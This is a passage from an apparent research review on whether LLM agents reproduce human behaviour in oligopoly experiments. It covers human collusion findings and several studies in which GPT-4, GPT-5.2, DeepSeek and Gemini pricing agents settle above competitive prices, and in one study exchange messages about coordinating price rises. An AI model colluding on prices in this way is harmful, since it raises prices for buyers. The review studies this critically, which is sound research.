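In real data, too, a model can match people's answers fairly well and still estimate treatment effects poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three LLMs simulate 59,508 participants in a 62-country experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models' average error on individual answers was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as low as the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions. Their error on the effects of the interventions was about twice that of the regressions, roughly 9 points against 4. Across countries, the two kinds of error had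 a correlation of only 0.10. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that made the simulated answers most realistic, the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine cases. The models were small (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and the experiment used a questionnaire rather than a market, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over. The same methodological risk applies wherever researchers tune a prompt against a baseline and then use it to forecast a change.

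Human samples can also show similar treatment effects at different levels of cooperation. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 lifted first-round cooperation from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated from newer experiments that cooperation among inexperienced subjects facing the same payoffs would rise from 49% to 62%. The increases are similar, at 17 and 13 percentage points, even though the levels are 26 to 30 points apart. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played against a computer program and competed for a single prize, which may explain the difference in levels. An LLM agent that misses a human average by twenty points may therefore be no further from it than another human sample would be, which is a good reason to put more weight on treatment effects than on levels.

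An agent may respond to treatments that don't affect people. A simulated experiment measures a treatment's effect on the LLM's output, which may differ from its effect on people, according to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026). *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a critical look at how researchers validate such simulations, cites a finding that LLMs produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model. Researchers who check only the effects that people show will miss these discrepancies.

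Some of the clearest evidence on individual behaviour comes from a prisoner's dilemma in which each player faces several neighbours at once. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) ran nine LLMs through an experiment that people had already played, and kept the model whose average cooperation came closest to the human average. On a regular grid, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. Its agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average, against 37% for people, which is only a fair match given that the model was chosen for its closeness on this measure. Cooperation also varied less across agents than across people, with a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spread was close to the human figure (0.148 against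 0.158). The agents' responses to what their neighbours had just done still differed from people's.

An agent can also fail as a stand-in by playing too well. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, distinguishes agents that fall short of the textbook solution from agents that reach it where people do not. Better models may fix the first problem but will not fix the second. For example, an agent that makes exactly 33 units from the first round onwards would play the Cournot solution but would be a poor copy of a human subject. The distinction is useful, but Teo's larger scheme, which treats human behaviour as the textbook solution plus a correction, fits repeated games badly because they have many solutions and it is unclear which one to correct.

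### Two research aims

How much these mismatches matter depends on what the researcher wants the agents for. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, want to use them to learn about people. They treat the LLM as a model of a human being that an economist can give preferences and information and then place in a scenario. They call it *homo silicus*, by analogy with *homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. In one of their examples, GPT-4 judges a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. About 82% of the people in the original survey called the increase unfair. Horton and colleagues gave the model political identities and varied the size of the increase, which the original study had not done. GPT-4 rated larger increases as less fair, and "libertarian" agents objected to them less. In about half of the combinations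 of identity and price increase, all 100 answers were identical, a narrow spread like Model C's.

Their claims for the method are more modest than the label suggests. They say they "recapitulate" experiments, avoiding the word "replicate", and they place the work closer to economic theory than to data. They also hold that findings about people still need to be confirmed with people. All three have a financial interest in a company that makes software for such simulations. The obvious use of the method is to pilot experiments or search for hypotheses, and a rough match on treatment effects may be enough for that. Estimating how large an effect is, or how many markets will collude, requires much more.

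Fish and colleagues, whose pricing agents settled above the Nash price, distinguish their work from Horton's in a footnote. They treat AI agents as "a completely new kind of economic agent" that deserves its own behavioural analysis because firms have begun to let such systems set prices. If LLM agents in the Cournot market above settle at 50 units where people settle at 60, a researcher with Horton's aim would treat the gap as an error to correct or at least explain. For Fish and colleagues, the 50 would be the result, and the uncertainty would be whether the prompt, model and market in the experiment resemble those a real firm would use.

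## What people do in oligopoly experiments

Two people running the firms in the Cournot market above produce about 59 units in total, which is less than the Nash output of 66 but more than the monopoly output of 49.5. Huck and colleagues found this by running the same market with two, three, four and five firms. They recruited 84 subjects, formed six markets of each size and had each group play 25 rounds without communicating.

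### The number of firms

| Firms | Nash total output | Observed output ÷ Nash output | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 74.25 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 82.5 | 1.05 | −0.11 |

The ratios come from Huck and colleagues, and the index values come from Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, who had the original data. A ratio of 0.89 would normally give the duopolies an index of 0.44, but the value here differs because the original table prints their Nash output as 66.67, where the formula gives 66. Adding a third firm removes almost all of the restraint, and with five firms the market is slightly more competitive than Nash.

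Part of the fall in price as firms enter has nothing to do with collusion, because the Nash price itself drops from 34 with two firms to 17.50 with five. Economists call the additional change, the loss of restraint relative to Nash, the number effect. An LLM agent that always played the Nash quantity would therefore roughly reproduce the fall in price but show no number effect.

The same pattern appears when sellers set prices. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's 2000 experiment, the seller with the lowest price took the whole market. Horstmann's conversion gives an index of 0.26 for two sellers, 0.07 for three and 0.08 for four. Dufwenberg and Gneezy reshuffled the groups after every round, so a seller could not punish the rival who had just undercut them. Retaliation therefore can't explain why the pairs priced above cost, and "tacit collusion" is too strong a term for what they did.

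Chance can strongly affect the results of experiments with only about six markets per treatment, so meta-analyses are valuable. Engel computed a collusion index for about 500 settings, drawn from more than 100 of the papers in his 2007 survey. Most features of a market affected collusion on their own, and many also altered one another's effects. A later version, *Tacit Collusion* (Engel 2015), covers 140 papers and measures collusion from the outcome where price equals cost, because merger authorities care about harm to buyers. On that scale, a three-firm market that Fouraker and Siegel ran in 1963 scores 0.40. Measured from the Nash outcome, the same market scores −0.21, because its output was above the Nash level.

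Horstmann looked only at ten experiments that varied the number of firms. In fifteen of the sixteen treatments that compare duopolies with the next larger market under the same rules, the duopolies have the higher index. The levels of the index are much less consistent. Price-setting duopolies range from 0.11 to 0.50 and quantity-setting duopolies from −0.24 to 0.40, with six of the eight quantity-setting figures below zero. Huck and colleagues' well-known duopolies are at the top of the quantity-setting range. An LLM agent with an index of −0.1 in a two-firm Cournot market would therefore seem to match human behavior when compared with Fouraker and Siegel's data, but not when compared with Huck and colleagues'.

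It is less clear whether a fourth firm makes a further difference. Only three experiments in Horstmann's collection had both three-firm and four-firm markets, and the average index was 0.04 with three firms and 0.05 with four. Horstmann then ran his own experiment, where 212 students competed for 60 rounds with slightly different products.

| Firms | Index, firms setting prices | Index, firms setting quantities |
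|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The thesis found no statistically significant difference in collusion between markets with three and four firms, and concluded that they are equally competitive. But the published article, *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), reports that collusion falls strictly from two to three to four firms, based on two experiments with 368 participants and the earlier literature. The student averages had also shown less collusion with four firms than with three, so the difference is probably real but too small for most experiments to detect.

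The levels in that table are also far above those in Huck and colleagues' markets. Even with four firms, supposedly too many to collude, they are more than a quarter of the way from Nash to monopoly. One possible reason is that Horstmann placed the monopoly choice at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 in every treatment. He did so to make it equally easy to find in each, but putting it at a round number in the middle of the scale may have made it easy to find throughout.

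People also compete less when they set prices than when they set quantities. In Horstmann's meta-analysis, the index is about 0.23 lower in Cournot markets, where firms set quantities. The ranking reverses when the index is measured from the point where price equals cost, because Cournot firms earn a profit even at the Nash equilibrium.

### Headcount or incentives

Adding a firm to a Cournot market changes the gain from cooperating as well as the number of people who must cooperate. In the two-firm market, each firm earns 136 more per round at monopoly output than at Nash output, and a firm that makes the best deviation from monopoly output earns a further 153 for one round. The ratio of these gains, 0.89, is the Friedman index. With four firms, the index falls to 0.64, and the continuation probability required for collusion rises from 0.53 to 0.61.

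*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) separates the effect of the number of firms from the effect of the incentive to collude. It compares ordinary markets of two and four firms with adjusted markets of two, three and four firms, in which a firm's profit depends on its rivals' average output instead of their total. The adjustment keeps the Nash, monopoly and competitive quantities, the profits at each, and the Friedman index the same for any number of firms. Among the 96 subjects in the ordinary markets, the number of firms had its usual effect. Among the 264 in the adjusted markets, it had no effect on average output or profit, but smaller markets produced more collusive choices and also more competitive ones.

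Subjects in the adjusted markets also chose from a narrower range of quantities, labeled so that the key outcomes did not fall on round numbers. Hanaki and Masiliūnas therefore attribute the usual effect of adding firms to incentives or conspicuous numbers, not to the number of firms itself. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Across the treatments in Horstmann's meta-analysis, the Friedman index had essentially no correlation with collusion measured relative to the Nash equilibrium. In *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, Fiala and Suetens (2017) did find a positive relationship between the two in a larger set of markets with more than two firms.

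The adjusted design would make a good test for LLM agents. Economics textbooks teach that many competitors mean tough competition, and a model trained on them could start cutting prices as soon as its prompt mentions four firms. That would look like human behaviour in ordinary markets but not in the adjusted ones.

### Communication

Letting subjects talk to each other changes outcomes more than anything else in this literature. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had 168 students set prices between 0 and 100 for an identical good that cost nothing to make. The lowest price won all 300 simulated buyers. Groups of two, four, six or eight first played 29 rounds in silence, then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each decision. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) ran a similar comparison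 with 180 subjects in Huck and colleagues' Cournot market, but used different people for the silent and talking groups. The averages, converted to the collusion index, are as follows.

| Firms | Prices, silent | Prices, with chat | Quantities, silent | Quantities, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
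| 8 | 0.01 | 0.55 | – | – |

The number effect appears again in the silent columns for both kinds of market. With chat, it disappears in Cournot markets, where groups of any size end up close to monopoly, and is weaker in price-setting markets. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much cheating hurts the other firms. A seller who undercuts the others leaves them with nothing for that round, whereas a Cournot firm that overproduces only reduces its rivals' profits.

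Standard theory does not easily explain these results. Chat is not binding, so it doesn't change the gain from cheating or the losses from retaliation. At best, it helps players coordinate on one of many equilibria. Yet the eight-firm groups kept prices at 55 on average in a game that, by the usual calculation, had no collusive equilibrium. Eight Bertrand firms need a continuation probability of at least 0.875 to sustain collusion, and Fonseca and Normann's game continued with probability 5/6 (about 0.833) after the guaranteed rounds.

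Subjects used the chat to agree on numbers. In the Cournot market, pairs mentioned "25" unusually often, groups of four "12" and groups of six "8". These numbers are each firm's share of the monopoly quantity, rounded to whole units. Without chat, pairs came within one unit of the monopoly outcome in 23% of rounds, and larger groups never did. With chat, pairs did so in 63% of rounds, groups of four in 67% and groups of six in 49%. Chat also made groups more alike. Across duopolies, the standard deviation of output per firm fell from 2.95 units to 0.86.

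The effect of chat can persist after the chat ends. Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four firms talk in the first phase and then switched the chat off. Selling prices averaged 89 with chat and 67 afterwards, while groups of four that had never talked averaged 6. Another set of groups played both phases without chat and stayed below 6 throughout, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference. With only six markets on each side and great variation among them, the comparison with the groups that had never talked falls just short of the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.055). Still, it implies that a group's history matters as well as its current rules. If a researcher gives agents a chat channel in one phase and removes it in the next, human-like agents should keep prices up.

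### Information about rivals

Whether players can see what each rival earned also affects how competitively they play. Fiala and Suetens collected 18 studies with 50 treatments and 1,339 participants, all with more than two firms and no communication. The average index was −0.15, so markets were on average more competitive than Nash. The average was −0.53 in treatments that displayed each rival's profit and about zero in the others. When they controlled for other features, most of their estimates of the effect were between 0.48 and 0.78 index points.

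Imitation is one explanation. Every firm in a Cournot market sells at the same price, so as long as that price exceeds the unit cost, the firm that produces most earns most. Suppose one firm in the two-firm market makes 30 units and the other makes 36. The price is 34, and they earn 990 and 1,188. A player who copies the more successful firm moves to 36. If everyone keeps copying whoever earned most, and players occasionally try a higher output, total output rises until the price equals the unit cost. Fiala and Suetens also suggest that showing people profits may make them more selfish or more sensitive to inequality.

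They favour the explanation that the effect builds up during play, because the display had no significant effect on first-round choices. But this evidence is weak, because the first-round estimate was −0.48, as large as some of the whole-game estimates, and too imprecise to rule out much.

Seeing what rivals chose, as opposed to what they earned, seems to help cooperation, but this result is fragile. When Fiala and Suetens dropped the studies designed to test feedback, the benefit of seeing rivals' total output disappeared, while the harm from seeing individual profits remained. Even the finding on profits has exceptions. The students in Horstmann's experiment could see what every rival earned and colluded a great deal. Fiala and Suetens also cite a Cournot experiment in which subjects could communicate and displaying profits increased collusion.

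Prompts for LLM agents often include a table of past rounds, and researchers can easily add a column for each rival's profit without thinking of it as a treatment. In experiments with people, showing rivals' profits can shift outcomes by half the distance between Nash and monopoly.

### Long horizons

Most of these experiments last between 20 and 60 rounds. To see what happens in longer games, *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) cut each round to four seconds and ran 1,200 rounds in under two hours. The 72 subjects played Cournot games in groups of two or three and changed partners every 400 rounds. They did not know how quantities translated into profits, but they saw everyone's quantity and profit after each round.

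Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated Friedman and colleagues' experiment in Heidelberg with two and four firms. They used the linear market from Huck and colleagues' experiment and kept the same groups throughout. The index values below use median quantities for Friedman and colleagues and mean quantities for Oechssler and colleagues, so the direction of the two results can be compared more reliably than their size.

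| Markets | First 50 rounds | Last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, two firms | −0.53 | 0.94 |
| Friedman, three firms | −0.31 | 0.23 |
| Heidelberg, two firms | −0.51 | 0.45 |
| Heidelberg, four firms | −1.25 | −0.33 |

Output in all four kinds of market started well above the Nash level, as we would expect from imitation, and then fell. In Friedman and colleagues' duopolies it fell almost to the monopoly level. They describe their three-firm markets as deep in collusive territory, which seems too strong for a median index of 0.23. In Heidelberg, output in the four-firm markets stopped falling after about 600 rounds. None of those six markets became permanently collusive in 1,200 rounds without communication, although four people can collude when they are allowed a minute of chat per round.

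Friedman and colleagues also found that in the first 50 rounds, subjects moved towards the quantity of the biggest producer. By the last 50, they moved towards the average quantity of the others instead. Matching a rival is a crude rule, but it punishes a firm that expands and rewards one that cuts back. Subjects did not come to match their rivals by working out the theory. In quizzes after the experiment, most knew they could gain by deviating from full collusion, but very few knew the best reply to the Nash quantity.

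Fonseca and colleagues' silent duopolies behaved similarly under more ordinary conditions. For each extra unit a rival had produced in the previous round, a player produced about 0.23 units more. A player who maximised the current round's profit against that quantity would have produced half a unit less. The researchers warn that their estimate may be too high because they did not record what players expected their rivals to do. The gap between +0.23 and −0.5 is still wide enough to be a useful test of whether an agent responds to rivals as people do. In silent markets with four or six firms, they found no clear response in either direction.

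Friedman and colleagues' subjects colluded even though they knew the game was finite. In the example the paper traces in detail, the collusion broke down only in the last few rounds.

The pace of decisions matters separately from the length of the game. In another of Horstmann's experiments, 240 students played for about half an hour, either in 60 ordinary rounds or in near-continuous time, where the market updated every fifth of a second. The collusion index was about 0.11 lower in continuous time for prices and quantities, although theory and earlier experiments had led him to expect more collusion.

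### From students to firms

The human subjects in these experiments are themselves stand-ins for managers. Most are students, and they earn modest sums, about £14 on average for an hour in Fonseca and Normann's experiment and about €15 in the Cournot version. Engel notes that results from related games usually hold qualitatively when experimenters raise the stakes, but he accepts that only testing the game in question can show whether its results do too.

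Managers have occasionally taken part, as in Waichman, Requate and Siang (2014), which put both students and managers in Cournot markets. According to Horstmann's table, without communication the index was −0.15 in student duopolies and −0.27 in three-firm student markets, compared with −0.05 and −0.06 for managers. The managers were a little less competitive, and the number effect among them was too small to be significant. One experiment with about ten manager markets of each size can't show that the number effect is limited to students, but it does mean that the most famous regularity in the field has little direct support from people who run businesses.

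How the instructions describe the game also affects behaviour. Engel reports that in one of his experiments, people who were told they were competing in a market cooperated significantly less than people who saw the same payoffs without that description. He therefore excluded most unframed games from his meta-analysis. Researchers should compare LLM agents with people who were given a similar description of the game. If a prompt tells the agent it is a pricing manager, for example, the human data should come from experiments presented as markets.

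Even for students, an average can be a poor guide to individual markets. The spread among Fonseca and colleagues' nine silent duopolies corresponds to about 0.36 on the collusion index. If Huck and colleagues' duopolies varied as much, their average of 0.40 over six markets would be compatible with true values from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Three of the six Heidelberg duopolies sustained the monopoly output and the other three settled near Nash, so they did not cluster around their average, much like the invented human pairs in the previous section's example. Oechssler and colleagues point out that hardly any market was at the overall median.

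Studies of detected cartels find no simple relationship between the number of firms and collusion, and many cartels had large memberships, which seems to contradict the laboratory results. Fonseca and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because two firms that can keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk a fine by talking, while larger groups have much to gain from it. In their Cournot markets, chat raised the group's total profit per round by about 168 with two firms, 841 with four and 1,308 with six. In the price-setting markets, the gain was largest with four firms. Field studies also miss the cartels that investigators never catch. The argument reconciles the two kinds of evidence, but it doesn't confirm the laboratory results, because field studies would also find a weak relationship if the laboratory were a bad model of firms.

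Laboratory markets leave out much that might matter. For example, they usually have identical firms and no antitrust authority. Fonseca and Normann ask readers to take their results qualitatively, and Horstmann describes laboratory work as strong on cause and effect but potentially weak on external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment. Even an LLM agent that perfectly predicted what students do in a laboratory would leave us as uncertain as before about how an airline or a cement maker behaves.

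### What a stand-in should reproduce

The regularities below concern changes and patterns more than levels. Some are better established than others, so a language model's failure to reproduce the one in the first row should count for more than a failure to reproduce the one in the fifth.

| Feature of the market | What people do | Strength of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more firms instead of two, no communication | The index drops, by about a quarter of a point on average | Strong: fifteen of sixteen comparisons |
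| Four firms instead of three | A small further drop, if any | Disputed: needs large samples |
| More firms, same incentives | No change in average output; less spread | One experiment with 264 subjects |
| Free chat before each decision | A large rise: close to monopoly in Cournot markets, smaller with many price-setting firms | Strong: every price-setting group raised its prices |
| Chat removed after a period of use | Prices stay high | Six groups of four firms |
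| Each rival's profit on display, no chat | More competition, by half a point or more | Fairly strong for three or more firms, with exceptions |
| Hundreds of rounds with unknown payoffs | Competition first, then collusion between two firms but not among four | Two experiments, with six groups of each size |
| A rival raises output in a two-firm Cournot market | The other firm raises its own output in the next round | Moderate: the estimate may be too high |
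| Several groups under identical rules | Some settle near monopoly and others near Nash or below | Strong for silent duopolies |

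## LLM agents setting prices against one another

In an early study, *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, Han, Wu and Xiao (2023) had two GPT-4 agents run firms that sold similar products. The one-shot Nash price in their market was 6 and the joint monopoly price was 8. The agents exchanged no messages, yet their prices settled at around 7, or 0.5 on the collusion index. Han and colleagues presented the agents as a cheaper alternative to human subjects, but they reported only one or two runs of each condition and did not test people in the same market. The larger experiments that followed did not test people either, so comparisons with people must rely on human experiments in other markets.

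### The market and the agents

Fish and colleagues closely followed a market that Calvano and colleagues had used in 2020 to study an older kind of pricing program, and later experiments with LLM agents use it too. Two firms sell slightly different products, and buyers choose between them according to a logit formula, a standard model in which each option's share depends on how attractive it is relative to the others. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

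q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 controls how sensitive buyers are to price differences, and a smaller number makes them more sensitive. Each unit costs 1 to make. In two thirds of the runs, Fish and colleagues multiplied prices and costs by 3.2 or 10, in case the model's behavior depends on the price level. The prices below are on the original scale.

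A run lasts 300 rounds. In each round, every agent receives a prompt with its instructions, its unit cost and a price above which it is told no customer would buy. The prompt also includes both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with the agent's own sales and profits, and two files the agent wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. The agent then writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price.

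The files matter because an LLM keeps no memory between calls. In a market with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its files, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them after every round.

The agents are not told the demand formula, the number of rounds, or whether the rival is a person or a program, and they cannot send messages. Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, called the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt here. Both make long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt repeats this goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt encourages risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

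Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. A model that can't do this might charge too much simply because it is bad at pricing.

### The benchmarks

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives the two benchmark prices for this market. A firm that raises its price earns more on each unit but loses some buyers. If its share of all potential buyers is s, these effects balance when

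p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s).

In the one-shot Nash equilibrium both firms charge the same price, so s depends on that price alone. The equation holds at a price of 1.473, where each firm serves about 47% of buyers and the other 6% buy nothing. A single owner of both products would not mind buyers switching from one to the other. The condition then becomes

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s),

which holds at 1.925. Each product now has a share of about 36%, and 27% of buyers buy nothing. Profit per firm rises from 22.3 at the Nash price to 33.75.

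If one firm keeps its price at 1.925, the other can earn about 41.2 in a single round by charging about 1.66. Under grim trigger, the undercutting firm would gain 7.4 for one round and then lose 11.5 in every later round, so undercutting doesn't raise its expected profit when the continuation probability is at least 0.39. In theory, a long game can therefore easily support collusion, although the agents would have to discover these numbers by trial and error.

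### What the agents charged

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each prompt. They gave both agents in a market the same prompt and averaged prices over the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the Nash level under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 (an index of 0.48) with the undercutting prompt and were substantially higher with the profit prompt, sometimes exceeding the joint monopoly price. Total profits under the profit prompt were close to the monopoly level.

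Changing the last few lines of the instructions can determine whether GPT-4 matches the human level. In the experiments Horstmann collected, human price-setting duopolies had index values between 0.11 and 0.50. Agents with the undercutting prompt are at the top of that range, and agents with the profit prompt are above it. The undercutting prompt does not seem to work by giving agents new information. Agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more.

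When an agent with one prompt competed against an agent with the other, both still priced above the Nash equilibrium price. The agent with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival, so a seller that wanted high profits would not necessarily choose that prompt unless it expected its rival to do the same.

Telling the agents to value early profits more had no visible effect on their prices. In 12 further runs, Fish and colleagues modified the undercutting prompt to state that sooner profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, and they cite a 1993 laboratory experiment by Feinberg and Husted that found this effect in people. The agents' average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as before, but their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that a sentence about discounting the future may have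 drawn more attention to the future. The agents appear to have failed to reproduce a human treatment effect, but the instruction was vague. An experimenter would normally give people a specific discount rate or continuation probability.

The main result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the profit prompt and high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. They describe prices as about halfway between Nash and monopoly, which fits the median (an index of 0.55) better than the mean (0.70). Two firms that both charged 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each, but the average profit was 27.2. Prices must therefore have differed considerably between firms or between runs, with some too high or too far apart to be profitable.

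Garra's replication with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found a similar effect of the prompt but lower prices. With the profit prompt, 76% of the 21 runs ended above the Nash price and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, 29% ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. In the 14 runs with unscaled prices, seven for each prompt, the index was 0.57 with the profit prompt and −0.17 with the undercutting prompt. The profit prompt therefore raised prices in both models, but not every model reaches supracompetitive prices under both prompts.

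### Do worries about price wars keep prices high?

Agents often write reasons for their prices in their plans, but these reasons may have little to do with how the LLM chose those prices. Fish and colleagues therefore tested whether the plans affect prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans from the main experiment, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of the 221.

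In a test they call implantation, Fish and colleagues returned to a point between rounds 2 and 13 of a finished run, replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its recorded insights and asked it for a price again. One of the three sentences they used advised the agent to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". They tried each sentence on both agents in all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

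The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 for agents with the profit prompt, whose behaviour may already have reflected such concerns. Four sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038 on average. Since Fish and colleagues erased the insights in both tests, the erasure alone cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other.

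This is good evidence that the content of the notes affects the price, but not that worries about price wars explain most of the collusion. The increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, and about a fifth of the amount by which prices ended up above Nash under the undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues accordingly call these worries a contributing factor. But they measured the effect of one sentence on one early price, and notes that agents carry forward for 300 rounds could have a larger effect.

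Experimenters cannot rewrite a person's thoughts and replay the round, so the nearest human evidence is correlational. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Y. Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with low skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how profitable it would be. In practice, the low-skill managers also charged less and got into more price wars. The difference between the two groups resembles the difference between agents given the two prompts, although it may have quite different causes.

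### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous round. With the profit prompt, the coefficient was 0.48 on the agent's own last price and 0.10 on its rival's. With the undercutting prompt, the coefficients were 0.28 and 0.02. If a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt would cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and by about 2 cents in total if the rival kept its price low. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, which is steeper and more persistent under the profit prompt, where prices are also higher.

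However, a firm in this market should follow its rival's price down even if it cares only about current profit. Near the Nash equilibrium, the price that maximises the current round's profit falls by about 4 cents for every 10 cents the rival cuts. The positive coefficients could therefore come from agents that adjust slowly and incompletely towards their best reply, without punishing their rivals. In Cournot markets the sign is more informative, because the best reply to a rival's expansion is to produce less, whereas people in silent duopolies produced more. To test for punishment in a price-setting market, a researcher would have to make one agent cut its price and see whether the other cuts by more than would maximise its current profit.

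Garra's estimates also cast doubt on the link between steeper responses and higher prices. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the coefficient on the rival's price was 0.08 with the profit prompt and 0.17 with the undercutting prompt, whereas Fish and colleagues found the opposite order. Garra's agents changed their prices very little from round to round, so the estimates may mostly reflect what happened after prices had settled.

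### Messages and languages

People raise their prices sharply when they can talk, and Han and colleagues' agents did too. The agents could exchange messages up to three times before each decision. Their prices stabilized between the Nash and monopoly levels in under 50 rounds, compared with more than 300 without messages, and came close to the monopoly level of 8 after about 1,000 rounds. The agents often announced small price changes in advance, which may have kept rivals from mistaking a trial change for an attack. When Han and colleagues switched off the messages after round 400 in a copy of this run, prices fluctuated less and converged instead of breaking down. This resembles the human groups whose prices stayed high after experimenters removed the chat, but the agent result comes from a single run.

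In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, a later study of the same market, Neves and Bussmann (2026) of Brazil's competition authority found nothing like this. They wrote the prompts in English and translated them into Portuguese. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model specialised in Portuguese. "Active" agents were also told to explore prices in search of more profit. The figures below are the two firms' median prices, where the Nash price is 6 and the joint monopoly price is 8.

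| Model and language | Neutral, no messages | Active, no messages | Active, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.10 and 7.00 | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.49 and 7.36 | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 |

Among active agents, the average of the two medians was lower with messages than without in all three rows. Neves and Bussmann write that supracompetitive prices emerged in every scenario, and that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when agents could communicate. Their table contradicts both statements, since the Gemini agents that exchanged messages in Portuguese priced below Nash and earned less than those that did so in English.

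Many of the messages would interest a competition lawyer. In round 17 of the English run, the agents discussed raising prices by 5 to 10 cents at a time and how much either could deviate from that range. In later rounds they repeatedly rejected "explicit collusion" while proposing to share the thresholds beyond which further price increases might hurt them. Yet their median prices were lower than those of the active English agents that could not talk, so someone judging by the messages alone would probably have misidentified the market with the higher prices.

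Language may well affect prices, but these data can't show by how much. Neves and Bussmann present representative runs, so each cell of the table describes one pair of agents. Gemini's prices were higher in Portuguese than in English in both conditions without messages and lower in the condition with messages, which could easily happen by chance. Han and colleagues' result on messages also rests on one full run, and explaining why the two studies disagree would take many more runs of both designs.

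### Mixing different sellers

Pairs of agents with the same model and instructions may coordinate unusually easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much collusion remains when the sellers differ. They used the market described above with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small reasoning model that anyone can download. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, which plays the same role as the continuation probability: 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones, for which only the current round should matter. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

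| Pair of sellers | Average price | Elevation above Nash | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Patient agents with a larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Patient and myopic agents | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One agent sees both firms' past prices, the other only its own | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 (lower price) | 8% | 0.24 |
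| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 (lower price) | 2% | 0.07 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | about 0% | 0.00 |

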